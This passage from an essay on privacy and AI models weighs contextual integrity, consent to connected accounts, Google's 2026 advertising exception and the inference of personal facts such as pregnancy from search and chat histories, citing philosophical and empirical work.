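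We can decide the Saturday case without them. Weak access alone can do harm. Register and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that uses personal information to reject a mortgage application before any human sees it. Under contextual integrity, an assistant counts as a recipient because of its role, whether or not it has a mind. So the premise is false as a general claim about privacy, even if Posner is right about sentience.

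He still has a point about degree, since a bad suggestion that only the user sees is a much smaller wrong than a message to the user's employer. Some people would rather confide in a machine because no person is listening, and Register and colleagues suggest that an AI therapist could offer "accessless" care to those who would otherwise avoid treatment. That benefit depends on keeping the records from everyone else, including the company's staff.

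### The cancer survivor's insurance form

A hypothetical case by KC and colleagues shows how a private answer can cause harm elsewhere. X has survived cancer and lives in a country that lets people like X apply for insurance without declaring the old diagnosis. X has turned on a chatbot's memory and tells the chatbot about the fear that the cancer will come back.

Later, X asks the same chatbot to help fill in an insurance questionnaire. The chatbot's draft doesn't mention cancer, but it refers to regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break. X submits it, and the insurer's software, which has no access to the chatbot, rates X as a higher risk.

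When the chatbot wrote the draft, every premise of the "nothing is lost" argument seemed to hold. The company already had the memory, the draft went only to X, and no one else had learned anything. Yet X ended up without the protection the law was supposed to give. What X had said while looking for comfort reached an insurer in a formal application. This changed the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle.

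KC and colleagues call this a compositional privacy harm and define it by three conditions: each step is lawful on its own, the harm depends on every step, and the whole chain breaks the norms of the original setting with a real effect on the person. A reviewer at the chatbot company would see only a secure memory that X chose to use, and a reviewer at the insurer would see only software that assessed the answers it received.

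The claim that every step is lawful is open to challenge. The chatbot's use of the memory may breach purpose limitation, the rule against reusing data for an incompatible purpose. The insurer may also have broken the law if the protection for survivors covers indirect signs of a diagnosis. KC and colleagues answer that, in either case, reviewing a single step would not reveal the problem. That is a good reply for regulators, but the example is less clear-cut if one of the steps was unlawful.

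X also read the draft, or could have, and might have deleted the two phrases. But X would have had to notice that regular hospital follow-ups can reveal almost as much as the word "cancer", and people ask for help with forms partly so that they don't have to check every phrase. What the form asked matters more. X's complaint is with the chatbot if it volunteered the follow-ups, but with the insurer's question if the form asked directly about recent hospital visits, since the chatbot then gave an honest answer.

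According to KC and colleagues, X would have been safe if the chatbot could have used only notes from similar settings. As a general rule, this would be too strict. The email about the nut allergy came from a clinic and the request for macarons is about cooking, so the rule would also block the allergy warning. The second step of Nissenbaum's test can distinguish the two cases. Using the allergy information in a cooking request serves the purpose of health care, but putting X's fear of cancer in an insurance form works against the reason X shared it.

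### Which norms to compare with

These verdicts all depend on someone choosing the right norms and purposes, and critics doubt that careful people would make the same choices. The legal scholar Michael Birnhack objected in 2011 that many stages of the test require value judgments that vary with the person applying it. In 2019 the sociologist James Rule argued that conscientious analysts with the same facts would not necessarily reach the same conclusion.

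The Saturday example supports them. Suppose the assistant silently drops a wine tasting because of the pregnancy searches. One analyst may approve because health information is meant for protecting health. Another may object that the user had the right to decide who acts on a possible pregnancy, and that adults can choose their own drinks. The two could disagree this way even if they filled in the five parameters identically.

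Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, argues that the problem starts earlier, with the choice of comparison. Nissenbaum compared web search to a library, where borrowing records are confidential, and concluded that search companies should keep queries confidential too. But newspapers, television news and the Yellow Pages are also public sources of information, and their norms favor open access. If the evaluator compared web search to one of those, tracking searches might not look like a departure from any norm, and the evaluator would never reach the second step. Libraries also have conflicting norms, because the USA Patriot Act gave the government access to borrowing records after the September 11 attacks.

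An assistant has no obvious precursor either. A secretary would see the clinic appointment and keep quiet about it, while a close friend might ask how it went. Companies can influence which comparison users make by how they describe and design their products. In a talk that Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider summarize, Noah Apthorpe called the general tactic "context gaming", in which an organization shapes users' expectations until a questionable flow seems normal. He proposed asking, alongside Nissenbaum's question, whether the company needs the data for the task at all. By that test, an assistant planning Saturday should not use the reason for the appointment, even if it acts like a friend.

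Prégent also argues that contextual integrity can't judge socially disruptive technologies, such as the early World Wide Web or the contraceptive pill, until long after they arrive. These technologies change norms and values, so for some years there are no settled ones to judge them by. Van de Poel (2022) shares part of this worry in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change* and adds that the theory may miss some morally relevant effects of new technology.

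In her best reply, which predates Prégent's article, Nissenbaum accepted that many new practices have no reasonable precursor but said that the evaluator doesn't need one. It may be enough to map the flow of information and go straight to interests, values and purposes. This deals with practices that escape notice because someone picked a convenient comparison. It doesn't answer Rule's objection, because people can still disagree about purposes. Following Rule, Prégent notes that Nissenbaum takes the purposes of US health care to include curing illness and relieving suffering, while someone looking at how the system runs might name efficient diagnosis and getting drugs to market quickly.

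Still, the objection from disruption seems overstated for most of what assistants do. The norms of medicine, friendship and restaurants are older than Gemini, and they still apply when it can read the related mail. The original sender and the conditions of the original message are as clear as before, and only the recipient is new. The objection is stronger where people use the assistant in a way that has no older counterpart, such as confiding in it every night for a year.

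On disagreement, Nissenbaum cites two large surveys in which people judged short descriptions of information practices. All five parameters affected their judgments, and when a description left some out, people filled them in differently. That suggests some disputes about privacy come from incomplete descriptions, though it doesn't show that people agree once the description is complete. Nissenbaum (2007) had also presented the theory as a framework for evaluating flows, not as a full definition of privacy. It can be useful by helping two people see exactly where they differ, as it does with the wine tasting.

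### If judges applied the theory

Disagreement is more dangerous in court, where one side can afford better lawyers. The law professor Diamantis argued in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025) that courts applying the theory would come to favor companies over the people whose data those companies use, even if every judge were neutral.

The judge would have to weigh freedom, efficiency, security and other unranked values, and decide what the social setting is. Nissenbaum sees Google users as library readers. Google could reply that they are its customers, or an audience for its advertisers. None of these descriptions is simply false, so the result may depend on who argues better.

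Comparisons that favor users can also be used against them. Diamantis had to show a driver's license to get his son a library card, so if Google is a library, it could claim the right to see identification before anyone runs a search.

His argument about slow change is the most troubling one for assistants. People complain about an abrupt new practice, but a company can move in steps too small for anyone to object to, and each step becomes part of the norm people use to judge the next. Google's own account of Personal Intelligence fits this pattern closely, moving from search history to email and photos, and then to personal information in every interaction.

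Legal errors would also tend to expand what companies are allowed to do. If a judge wrongly forbids a practice, the company can alter it slightly and try again, but if a judge wrongly allows one, the people affected can't easily reopen the question, and everyone gradually gets used to it. If judges wrongly allow a practice one time in ten, a company that tries ten variations in independent cases has about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting at least one through.

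Diamantis overstates the theory's weakness when he writes that it offers "no recourse" once norms have shifted. Nissenbaum also allows evaluators to test established norms against interests, values and purposes, and she hopes this will expose customs that merely suit the powerful. He may still be right about courts, where somebody has to notice the shift and sue before any evaluation can begin.

The ratchet also affects other theories of privacy. Under a pure consent rule, a company can rewrite its terms without waiting for norms to change. Diamantis concedes that every rival theory may be worse and that contextual integrity may erode privacy more slowly than they do. He is also predicting how contextual integrity would work as law, since US privacy law still rests mainly on notice and consent.

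He suggests three repairs: describe the setting from one party's point of view, such as the data subject's; rank the values that judges must weigh; and forbid some practices even if people have become used to them. He doubts that the result would still be contextual integrity, but someone deciding what an assistant may do has little reason to care what it is called. A ban on raising a suspected pregnancy unless the user asks would not weaken as habits changed, and outsiders could test whether an assistant followed it more easily than they could check its judgment about five parameters. The ban would need careful wording, because one covering all health information would also stop the assistant from mentioning the almonds.

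## Consent: what a user agrees to by connecting an account

A company could reply that no such ban is necessary, because the user has already agreed. Nobody forced them to connect a calendar, and adults may give up protections that other people would keep. Google's *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search*, the company's announcement of the feature for its search engine, calls connecting Gmail and Photos "strictly opt-in". Written out, the argument runs:

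1. The user switched the feature on.
2. Switching it on is consent.
3. That consent covers every later use of the data.
4. So each use is permitted.

If connecting an account counts as consent to any use of the information in it, an assistant may suggest a prenatal yoga class to anyone who has connected their calendar and search history, and the user has no grounds for complaint.

Philosophers distinguish the validity of consent from its scope. Consent is valid if it makes any act permissible, and its scope is the set of acts it makes permissible. Someone who lends a neighbor the car for the school run gives valid consent, but that consent doesn't cover taking the car to the mountains for a week.

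### What makes consent valid

The usual standard for consent comes from medicine. Susser (2019), in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, quotes the bioethicist Tom Beauchamp, who holds that a patient gives informed consent only by intentionally authorizing a professional to do something, "with substantial understanding and in substantial absence of control by others". A patient can receive information without understanding it, so a signed form is only evidence that they understood. The condition about control rules out threats and, arguably, offers that a person can't realistically refuse. Most accounts also require that people be able to withdraw their consent. For example, a volunteer can leave a drug trial halfway through, and the researchers may then do nothing further to them.

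Beauchamp asks for substantial, though not complete, understanding. Susser explains that the standard is still high because people who consent usually waive some of their rights and take on responsibility for what follows.

### Whether the user switched anything on

Users choose to connect their data in some products but not in others. Gemini users connect their apps themselves, "with a single tap", as Woodward puts it. But in January 2025, Meta began to personalize the answers of Meta AI, the chatbot in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, with data from its social networks. According to RetailWire's *Meta AI Personalizes Responses Using Your Facebook and Instagram Data*, the chatbot could, for example, combine a music video watched on Instagram with the home location in a Facebook profile to recommend a local concert. RetailWire cites a TechCrunch report that users could not opt out of this,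 although they could delete details that the chatbot had remembered.

If that report was right, the argument from consent doesn't apply to those users. The terms they accepted when they joined Facebook, perhaps fifteen years earlier, don't establish consent either, because nobody joining then was deciding anything about a chatbot. Being able to delete a detail is no substitute for being able to refuse, since the user can delete it only after Meta AI has stored it.

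Even in an opt-in product, changing a setting can have effects the user didn't intend. Gemini's Keep activity setting saves a user's chats. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), turning it back on also restores Gemini's access to apps the user had previously connected. So a user who only wants their chat history back may also reconnect their email.

### Whether switching it on is consent

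Tapping "connect" is a deliberate act, which makes it better evidence of consent than most of what is accepted as consent online, where companies often treat continued use of a website as agreement. It is harder to say whether the user's consent is also free and informed.

Users lose little by refusing at present, because Gemini still answers questions without access to their mail. That makes the choice freer than the one Susser describes, in which grandparents must accept a social network's terms or miss pictures of their grandchildren. But Fast Company Middle East's *Google promised not to show ads based on your emails* reports that Google has promoted Personal Intelligence through pop-ups in the Gemini app. A pop-up doesn't coerce anyone, but some people will agree just to close it.

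The bigger problem is that users may not understand what they are agreeing to. Susser cites a 2008 estimate by Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor that the average person would need 244 hours a year to read the privacy policies they encountered online, not counting time to understand them. Even a careful reader would face what the legal scholar Daniel Solove called the problem of aggregation in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013). Facts that reveal little separately can reveal a great deal together, and nobody can tell in advance which facts a company will combine. The Saturday user may have connected the calendar in January, when it held only dentist appointments and birthdays. They could not have considered then what an assistant might infer in June from the calendar and a week of searches.

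Nissenbaum argues that shorter, clearer notices can't fix notice-and-consent, because of what she calls the transparency paradox. A notice that describes every flow of data, with its conditions and exceptions, is too long for people to read or follow. A summary is easy to read but omits details that would have changed some readers' minds. Notice-and-consent requires a notice to be both complete and readable, and in nearly all cases a company can achieve one only by giving up the other.

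Google's *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* opens with a short list of assurances, including that personal data in Google Photos "is never used for ads". Further down the page, that promise has an exception for users who make the data available to services that support ads, for instance by connecting Photos to Search. The summary is wrong for those users, and fewer people read far enough to find the exception. Google could fix this by adding a clause, but some readers also care about human review, model training and retention, and a summary with a clause for each would soon be as long as the notice.

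Patients also sign consent forms for surgery without grasping the details, and few people conclude that surgeons operate without consent. Nissenbaum argues that this is acceptable because patients trust the system behind the form, with its years of training, licensing boards, professional codes and commitment to their well-being. The paradox still applies online, where users have only the agreement to rely on. Assistants have some backing of this kind, such as Google's guardrail for sensitive subjects, but unlike a surgeon, who can't change the licensing rules, Google wrote its guardrail and can change it.

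Solove later proposed treating the validity of consent as a matter of degree. In *Murky Consent* (2024), he argues that most privacy consent is a fiction, and that better forms won't make it real. He proposes that the law let such consent support only a weak license to use data. Companies that rely on it would owe people duties, including a duty of loyalty and duties not to thwart reasonable expectations or create unreasonable risks. On that view, tapping to connect an account would justify Gemini opening a restaurant's confirmation email, but not a use that would dismay the user. The tap would still matter even if these duties provided most of the protection, because it separates people who want a personal assistant from people who don't, and no regulator could make that choice for them.

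For users in the EU and the UK, Google gives performance of a contract, rather than consent, as its legal basis for handling data from connected services. It relies on consent only for certain features, such as Memory.

### What the consent covers

Even if the user understood enough and chose freely, the argument still depends on the third premise, that one tap covers every later use. This premise is the weakest part of the argument.

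In *The Scope of Consent* (2021), the philosopher Tom Dougherty argues that consent is behavior that expresses a person's will about how someone else may act. He concludes that its scope depends on evidence about the right way to interpret that behavior. The scope can't depend only on what the person privately had in mind, because nobody else can see that. Suppose a neighbor asks to borrow a car for the school run and the owner says "sure, take it." The request is part of the evidence, so the neighbor can't defend a trip to the mountains by pointing out that "take it" had no time limit.

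Much of the evidence about what a user agrees to by connecting an account comes from the company's consent screen and advertisements. Google advertises help with tires, trips and restaurants, so a user who connects Gmail has clearly agreed to let Gemini look up an old booking. It is less clear that the user has agreed to let Gemini guess at a pregnancy. Google does warn that connected data may concern health, but it also has a guardrail against Gemini making proactive assumptions about health, so it apparently doesn't interpret connecting an account as an invitation to make that guess.

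A user who connects an account to Gemini also agrees to some uses of their data that are not for their benefit. Google's help page lists three purposes for data from connected apps: to personalize Gemini with insights about the user and their relationships, to do things for the user, and to improve Google services "for everyone", which includes training generative AI models. Users who want only the first two can prevent training on future chats by turning off Keep activity, but Google says this makes Gmail, Calendar and the other Workspace apps unavailable in Gemini. Temporary chats are exempt from training, but the user has to start one each time.

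Google also says it trains models on the summaries, excerpts and inferences that Gemini produces while answering, not directly on anyone's inbox. But the "summary" of a short or especially relevant email may be the email itself, and the friend's message about the separation is both short and especially relevant.

According to the text, a user who accepts this bundle has agreed to training. But accepting is poor evidence that they wanted it, since someone who disliked training but badly wanted the restaurant lookup would also have accepted. In an earlier version of its help page on connecting apps to Search, Google asked users not to connect apps containing confidential information they wouldn't want a human reviewer to see. That advice is hard to follow because almost everyone's mailbox contains such information.

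The tap also gives Gemini access to data that arrives in a connected app later. Some of this is harmless, since few people would want to approve each new email. But the consent can also extend to other apps. According to the same help page for Search, connecting Workspace would give Search services access to Gmail first, and "later" to apps such as Calendar and Drive. On this wording, a user who was comfortable sharing their email would also have agreed to share the clinic appointment in their calendar.

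### The advertising exception of October 2026

Google had promised since 2017 not to show ads based on Gmail messages. Until October 16, 2026, its privacy policy said that it showed no personalized ads based on content from Drive, Gmail or Photos. *Blink and you missed it* (Ghedin, 2026) compares that sentence with the new one, which makes an exception for anyone who chooses to give another Google service with personalized advertising access to that content.

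The exception currently affects people who connect Gmail or Photos to Search. The policy also names Drive, but *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (2026) found on November 1 that users couldn't yet connect Drive to Search. Ghedin thinks that sharing content with the Gemini app also exposes it to ad targeting. That goes further than Google's own notice, which was updated ten days after the policy changed. In the notice, Google says it is not using Gemini chats to show ads and will say so clearly if this changes.

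Google says that connecting apps is opt-in and that it won't base ads directly on the inbox or photo library. But its help page says Search may use summaries, excerpts and inferences from them, and adds, "That same info may be used to show you ads". So Google might not use a restaurant's email to choose an ad, but it could use a note drawn from that email that the user likes Italian food. Google also excludes personalized ads based on sensitive categories such as health. That should rule out ads for prenatal vitamins, but it isn't obvious that a separation from a partner falls under any category Google names.

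Someone in the United States who connected Gmail to Search in the spring of 2026 did so under a privacy policy that ruled out ads based on Gmail. Before that changed, a Google spokesperson also told Fast Company Middle East that using Personal Intelligence to target ads was "not the case today". *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data* cites a report in The Verge that people who had already connected Gmail or Photos may now see ads based on what those apps contain.

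The new clause refers to users who "choose" to make their data available. This person did choose, but at a time when the policy promised no such ads, and that promise is strong evidence of what they agreed to. Google can't widen an old consent by describing it differently afterward. It needs a new act from the user, and continuing to use the service hardly counts, because someone who never heard of the change would continue too. Google could reply that a support document, found by Fast Company Middle East, already described using Search history for personalized ads, and that AI answers drawing on Gmail become part of that history. A very thorough reader might have seen the change coming, but few people should have to study a support page to find out that a plain sentence in the privacy policy doesn't hold.

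Shah (2026), in *Don't want Google using your Gmail or Photos info for ads*, calls the exception a loophole. That seems fair for people who connected their accounts before October. But it would be odd to tell someone who connects now, knowing about the clause, that they can't accept ads in exchange for a better search engine.

According to Susser, a US federal committee recommended in 1973 that people be able to stop information obtained for one purpose from being used for another without their consent. The Federal Trade Commission's own guidance in 2000 kept notice and choice but largely dropped the concern with specifying what the information would be used for.

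### Accepting broad terms with open eyes

The argument so far has relied on what users don't know, but some users are aware that they don't know the details. They may expect Gemini to find all sorts of things in their mail and prefer having the help to worrying about it. Choosing not to read the details is still a decision, and people often make it sensibly when they hire an accountant or hand a secretary their diary.

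Similarly, biobanks, which store tissue and blood for future medical studies, often ask donors for broad consent to research that nobody has designed yet. If broad consent were worthless, researchers would have to stop much of that work or contact every donor again for each study. Solove pointed out in 2013 that people can't manage their privacy through consent, but that rules overriding their choices deny them freedom more directly.

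Broad consent also makes the assistant more useful. The nut allergy warning relies on a fact the user never thought to list, so an assistant allowed to use only the facts its user had listed would not give the warning.

This defense works for many users, but the third premise still fails. Biobank donors accept unknown studies within a known purpose, usually with an ethics committee to review them, and would rightly object if the biobank passed their samples to an insurer. An employer gives a secretary the whole diary for the employer's own benefit. In both cases, the consent covers a wide range of information but only a limited purpose. People can meaningfully consent to an assistant using anything in their mail to help them, but training models for everyone or selling advertisements would require their specific agreement.

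The yoga class is meant to help, so a user who has knowingly given broad consent can't object that the assistant lacked permission, but they can still object that it behaved badly. A friend invited to speak frankly may still bring up a miscarriage at the wrong moment. The fourth line of the argument is only that the use is permitted, and a permitted use can be clumsy or unkind. The user also can't consent on behalf of other people, such as the former partner or the friend who wrote about the separation.

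### Changing one's mind

A user who regrets connecting the calendar can disconnect it. Google says this doesn't delete what Gemini has already saved in the user's activity, and that Gemini's answers may take days to reflect data deleted or changed in a connected app. *Google makes a privacy policy exception* (Sood, 2026) similarly warns that data saved by Search may outlast the original email or photo. Human reviewers see a subset of Gemini chats, which Google detaches from the user's account but keeps for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity. To withdraw as fully as possible, the user would have to disconnect the calendar and then find and delete every chat that mentioned the appointment, but this wouldn't remove anything a model had already learned in training.

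Google has made it easier for Gemini users to see what the chatbot remembers about them. In *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, Keverenge (2026) reported in November that Google was giving users a page where they can view, edit and delete these memories. The page is officially available to adults in the United States with a Google AI plan, but Android Authority, which published the report, also got it to work in web browsers on a free account outside the country. Users can also bring up the summary by asking Gemini, "What do you know about me?"

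The page should especially help users correct inferences. A user who finds a note wrongly saying that they live with a partner can correct it before Gemini makes another anniversary suggestion. The page is less useful for checking consent, because it doesn't show where Gemini used the facts it remembers, and it may not include an email that Gemini looked up for a single answer.

### Keeping notice without consent

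Susser accepts most of the case against consent but argues that companies should still explain what they do with people's data. Critics assume that notice matters only as a step toward informed consent, which requires a great deal of understanding because people waive rights by giving it. If firm legal limits prevented the worst practices, a notice wouldn't have to support a waiver, so it could be shorter and more vivid. It would still give people a rough idea of who has their data and what might be going wrong. It could also help advocates who act on users' behalf and push designers to keep users' interests in mind.

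The October change went roughly as Susser would predict. Very few users probably compared the two versions of the policy. Ghedin credits Android Authority with spotting the exception first, which was possible only because the policy was published. Within days, several outlets were explaining the exception and telling readers how to disconnect their apps.

It also showed how weak this protection is. Sood's instructions for disconnecting take five steps, and Ghedin, who writes about technology for a living, couldn't find the screen. Earlier in the year, Lena Cohen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Fast Company Middle East that it was "unacceptable" that a journalist had to ask Google how emails might feed into ad targeting. Susser would use notice to supplement firm legal limits. Without those limits, notice mainly protects people who follow technology news.

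### When to ask

Companies could ask for consent more or less often than they do now. The table compares three points at which the Saturday user might decide whether to give it.

| When the user decides | What they decide | Burden | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, on connecting the calendar | Whether the assistant may read it | One tap | Keeps out people who want none of this, but treats the clinic like a haircut |
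| By topic, in advance | Whether it may use health information, and for what | A few minutes, and a review now and then | Can keep the appointment's subject out and let the allergy in, if the assistant sorts records correctly |
| At each use | Whether it may use this appointment for this answer | A question for every record | The user knows exactly what they are agreeing to, until they stop reading the questions |

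If an assistant asked permission each time it used a personal record, people would soon approve the requests by reflex. A user who asks ten questions a day, with four records used per answer, would face about 14,600 requests a year. Asking can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent, since "May I take your possible pregnancy into account?" reveals the guess whatever the user answers.

Google already asks users for permission before some actions. Users can tell its assistant "Allow once", "Allow for this chat" or "Always allow", and before Gemini makes a phone call for someone, it confirms the information it plans to share. Asking often suits actions better than reading data, because there are fewer actions and a phone call is hard to take back.

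Google lets users choose which of its services may share data with one another. This gives them finer control than a single choice to connect an account, but coarser control than consent by topic. The choice covers ads, personalization and the development of new services together, although other settings affect some of these purposes. Choosing by service also doesn't separate information in the way people care about, since one calendar can hold both a clinic appointment and a friend's birthday.

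Consent by topic follows those lines more closely, but the user has to word it well. "Never use my health information" would block the warning about almonds, while "Use it for safety, or when I ask" would allow the warning and still keep the yoga class out of Saturday's list. The assistant would also have to recognize health information, which is easy with an email from a clinic and harder with a restaurant booking that the user canceled because of morning sickness. A sensible arrangement might use one tap for ordinary records and a few topic rules for health, money and relationships. The assistant would ask again only before using information for a new purpose, such as advertising, or sharing it with someone else.

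## Inferred facts and facts about other people

A rule such as "use my health information for safety, or when I ask" is easiest to apply when a record states the fact. The Saturday user's possible pregnancy is only inferred from other records. The rule also does not protect the friend who wrote about the separation and never connected an account or agreed to any terms.

### From searches to a pregnancy

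In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) describe how a system infers personal information in two steps. It first extracts the facts a person has stated, then draws conclusions that go beyond them. In their example, Alice asks ChatGPT to help her write to her manager for sick leave. She has stated only that she wants the leave, but ChatGPT could use general knowledge about workplaces to guess her position, her relationship with her manager and something about her health.

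A general user model continuously infers facts about its user. The one described in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) turns screenshots, notifications and emails into propositions, which are plain sentences about the user, and gives each a confidence score between 0 and 1. If a wedding invitation appears on the screen, "User is invited to friend's wedding" scores 1.0, while "User needs to buy or rent a suit" scores 0.4 because nobody wrote that anywhere.

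For Saturday, the observations would be the searches and the clinic appointment. It is safe to conclude that the user is curious about early pregnancy, but riskier to conclude that the user is pregnant. How much the appointment adds depends on the numbers. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 of every 100 people who make these searches are pregnant themselves. Twenty of the 40 have a clinic appointment that week, and so do six of the other 60, for their knees or anything else. Then:

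P(pregnant, given the searches and an appointment) = 20 / (20 + 6) ≈ 0.77

The appointment nearly doubles the system's confidence in the pregnancy, although it doesn't mention pregnancy. But six of the 26 people with these records are not pregnant, and some may have been searching because they had just miscarried. If the system adds the separation from the friend's message, the combination of pregnancy and separation can't be more likely than pregnancy alone, though the extra detail makes the conclusion sound better informed.

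Shaikh and colleagues' system doesn't do this sum. It asks a language model to rate its own confidence from 1 to 10, and when new observations arrive it asks again and rewrites the proposition. It also makes old propositions harder to retrieve. If a proposition has relevance *r* to some query, its adjusted relevance after *t* days is

*r* · exp(−2α*t*)

where α is a rate of decay that the language model picks for that proposition. This suits an interest that fades, but a pregnancy can end overnight. No rate of decay can account for that, so the system depends on noticing new evidence, and the user may not produce any.

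Commercial memory systems may keep less of the doubt about an inferred fact. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined 7,051 memory entries that ChatGPT had saved about 766 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Fewer than 5 percent followed a user's request to remember something. In some of their examples, ChatGPT stored a passing symptom, such as a cough, as a lasting condition. They don't count how often this happened, and OpenAI has since changed how memory works. Still, a note such as "User is pregnant" could stay in memory without a date or any sign that it began as a guess.

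### How often the guesses are right

Researchers were predicting traits from people's writing long before chatbots. *SPARC* (2026) traces the work back to systems that guessed writers' age and gender for a 2013 competition. In 2024, Robin Staab and colleagues showed that general-purpose language models could do it too. They tested eight attributes, including income and place of birth, on 520 real Reddit profiles, and the best model's first guess was right about 85 percent of the time.

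More recent results are in the same range. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods on invented profiles, and all three got 87 to 89 percent of the attributes right. On the comments of 208 real Reddit users, the paper's own method got age right 81 percent of the time and sex 88 percent. The marking was fairly generous, since an age range counted as correct if it contained the person's age. But all three methods used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so current models could well do better.

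Khan and colleagues also traced each guess to the comments behind it. For the Reddit users, the comments cited for a typical guess made up only about 3 percent of the person's comments. A model that saw only those comments still recovered the attribute 52 percent of the time, compared with 7.5 percent for the same number of random comments. So a few records can be enough to reveal something about a person. Deleting them would offer some protection, but the Saturday user would have to know which searches to delete.

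People may reveal more in a single conversation with a chatbot than in years of public comments. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) had a model infer personal attributes from 240 synthetic conversations about mental health, and it inferred an average of nine per conversation. Its first guess was right 76.5 percent of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right 94.3 percent of the time. These percentages cover only the attributes the model tried to guess.

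The most relevant evidence comes from the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in the same four countries, which Zaman and Garimella (2026) analyzed in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*. They removed every message flagged as directly stating something like the person's age, gender or religion, then asked an open model, Llama 3.3, to infer age group, gender and country from the rest. The model's F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. When it got gender or country right, it usually needed no more than the first 5 percent of a person's messages.

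The model was much less accurate for some groups than its averages suggest. It correctly identified 89 percent of the men, but only half of the women and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. It also misplaced about half of the Pakistani users, often in the United States or Britain. Its written explanations show that it made these errors because it tended to treat technical questions as a sign of a man, fluent English as a sign of an American and current interests as a sign of youth. An assistant that uses such guesses therefore reduces the privacy of users it identifies correctly, such as young male programmers, and gives others, such as female programmers, answers meant for someone else.

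Zaman and Garimella also had the Google and YouTube histories of 212 of the Indian participants, which are close to the account history that Gemini can use. Predictions from Google searches had an F1 score of 0.90 for gender, but a program that always answered "male" would have scored about 0.74 because 174 of the 212 were men. YouTube searches gave 0.83 for religion. No source scored above 0.62 for income or 0.52 for how people had voted.

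People judge roughly three in four inferences about themselves to be accurate. Monteiro and colleagues' 18 participants rated 77 percent of 215 inferences from their own ChatGPT histories as accurate. However, the participants had picked half of these inferences, and software had picked the rest because they were sensitive. Shaikh and colleagues' participants accepted 76 percent of the propositions drawn from their last 200 emails, including all the highest-confidence ones.

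The confidence scores were less useful. Shaikh and colleagues checked them with the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. The system scored 0.17, but giving every proposition a confidence of 0.76 would have scored about 0.18. Most of the system's error came from underconfidence, which is safer than overconfidence. Even so, a company that told its assistant to act on any inference scoring above 0.8 would be relying on a fairly rough estimate.

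Most of these tests concern lasting traits such as age and sex. Pregnancy is rarer and temporary, so an assistant would probably be worse at guessing it.

### Whether a correct inference can wrong someone

Suppose the guess is right, the company holds the searches lawfully, and only the user sees the result. In *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* (2022), the philosopher Jakob Mainz argues that the inference then does not violate the user's right to privacy. His "Inference Principle" holds that anyone who has obtained information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating that right. Judith Jarvis Thomson had made the related claim in *The Right to Privacy* (1975) that people can violate someone's privacy by how they look or listen, but not merely by knowing something.

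If a colleague turns down wine and soft cheese at dinner, the other guests may guess that she is pregnant. They have done nothing wrong by guessing. They could hardly help it, and a duty not to infer such things would rule out much of ordinary thought.

In *Privacy Rights and "Naked" Statistical Evidence*, Lauritz Munch (2021) compares looking into someone's safe with an X-ray device and predicting its contents from statistics. He argues that if the prediction is about as reliable as the X-ray, there need not be any moral difference between them. Benedict Rumbold and James Wilson (2019) argue in *Privacy Rights and Public Information* that people who make one fact public don't give up their claim to privacy over everything that others could infer from it. On this view, someone who posts a photograph from a hospital waiting room may still have a claim to privacy over their diagnosis, even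 if others could infer it from the photograph.

Mainz could answer Munch that the X-ray is wrong because its method gets around a lock the owner chose to put there, while a prediction doesn't touch the safe. This is a fair reply for a casual guess, but it is less convincing when someone sets out to discover what the lock was protecting. The dinner guests only noticed. If one of them had written down everything the colleague ate for a month in order to find out, most people would think the colleague had reason to complain, even though she had eaten every meal in plain view. A company that builds a system to draw conclusions about its users is more like that guest than like the others.

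The principle applies only to information obtained legitimately, and people can disagree about whether a company still holds searches legitimately when users typed them to get an answer and the company uses them to plan a weekend. The principle also concerns only the right to privacy. An employer who correctly guesses that an applicant is pregnant and rejects her for it has wronged her, whether or not the guess violated her privacy.

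In practice, the two sides disagree mainly about an inference that the assistant draws but never uses. Mainz would see no violation in it, while Munch's argument suggests that there could be one. Even on Mainz's view, there is a good reason not to store the inference, because a stored note can turn up in a later answer or in an app that ChatGPT shares memories with.

The philosopher Rima Basu argued in *What We Epistemically Owe to Each Other* (2019) that people can wrong one another simply by what they believe. For example, a woman might reasonably feel wronged if others incorrectly infer that she is a man because she writes good code, even if no other harm follows. It is debatable whether a language model believes anything, but the company that deploys it can find out which groups it misjudges.

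### When strangers' disclosures are enough

*Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum, 2014) describes a problem with relying on consent, which it calls the "tyranny of the minority". When a few people willingly disclose a fact about themselves, a company can infer the same fact about everyone who resembles them.

The best-known example of a company inferring personal facts is the American retailer Target. Charles Duhigg reported in *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (2012) that its statisticians studied customers who had signed up for a baby registry and given a due date. They found about 25 products, including lotion and vitamin supplements, that together indicated a pregnancy, and then scored other shoppers by what they bought. Unlike the registered customers, these shoppers had not agreed to tell Target about a pregnancy.

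An assistant company could do the same with searches. If a small share of users mention a pregnancy in conversation, the company can look at what those users searched for in the weeks before and apply the pattern to everyone else. The Saturday user could never mention a pregnancy and still match the pattern. To avoid that, they would have to stop searching for health information, which is a lot to give up to keep a pregnancy private.

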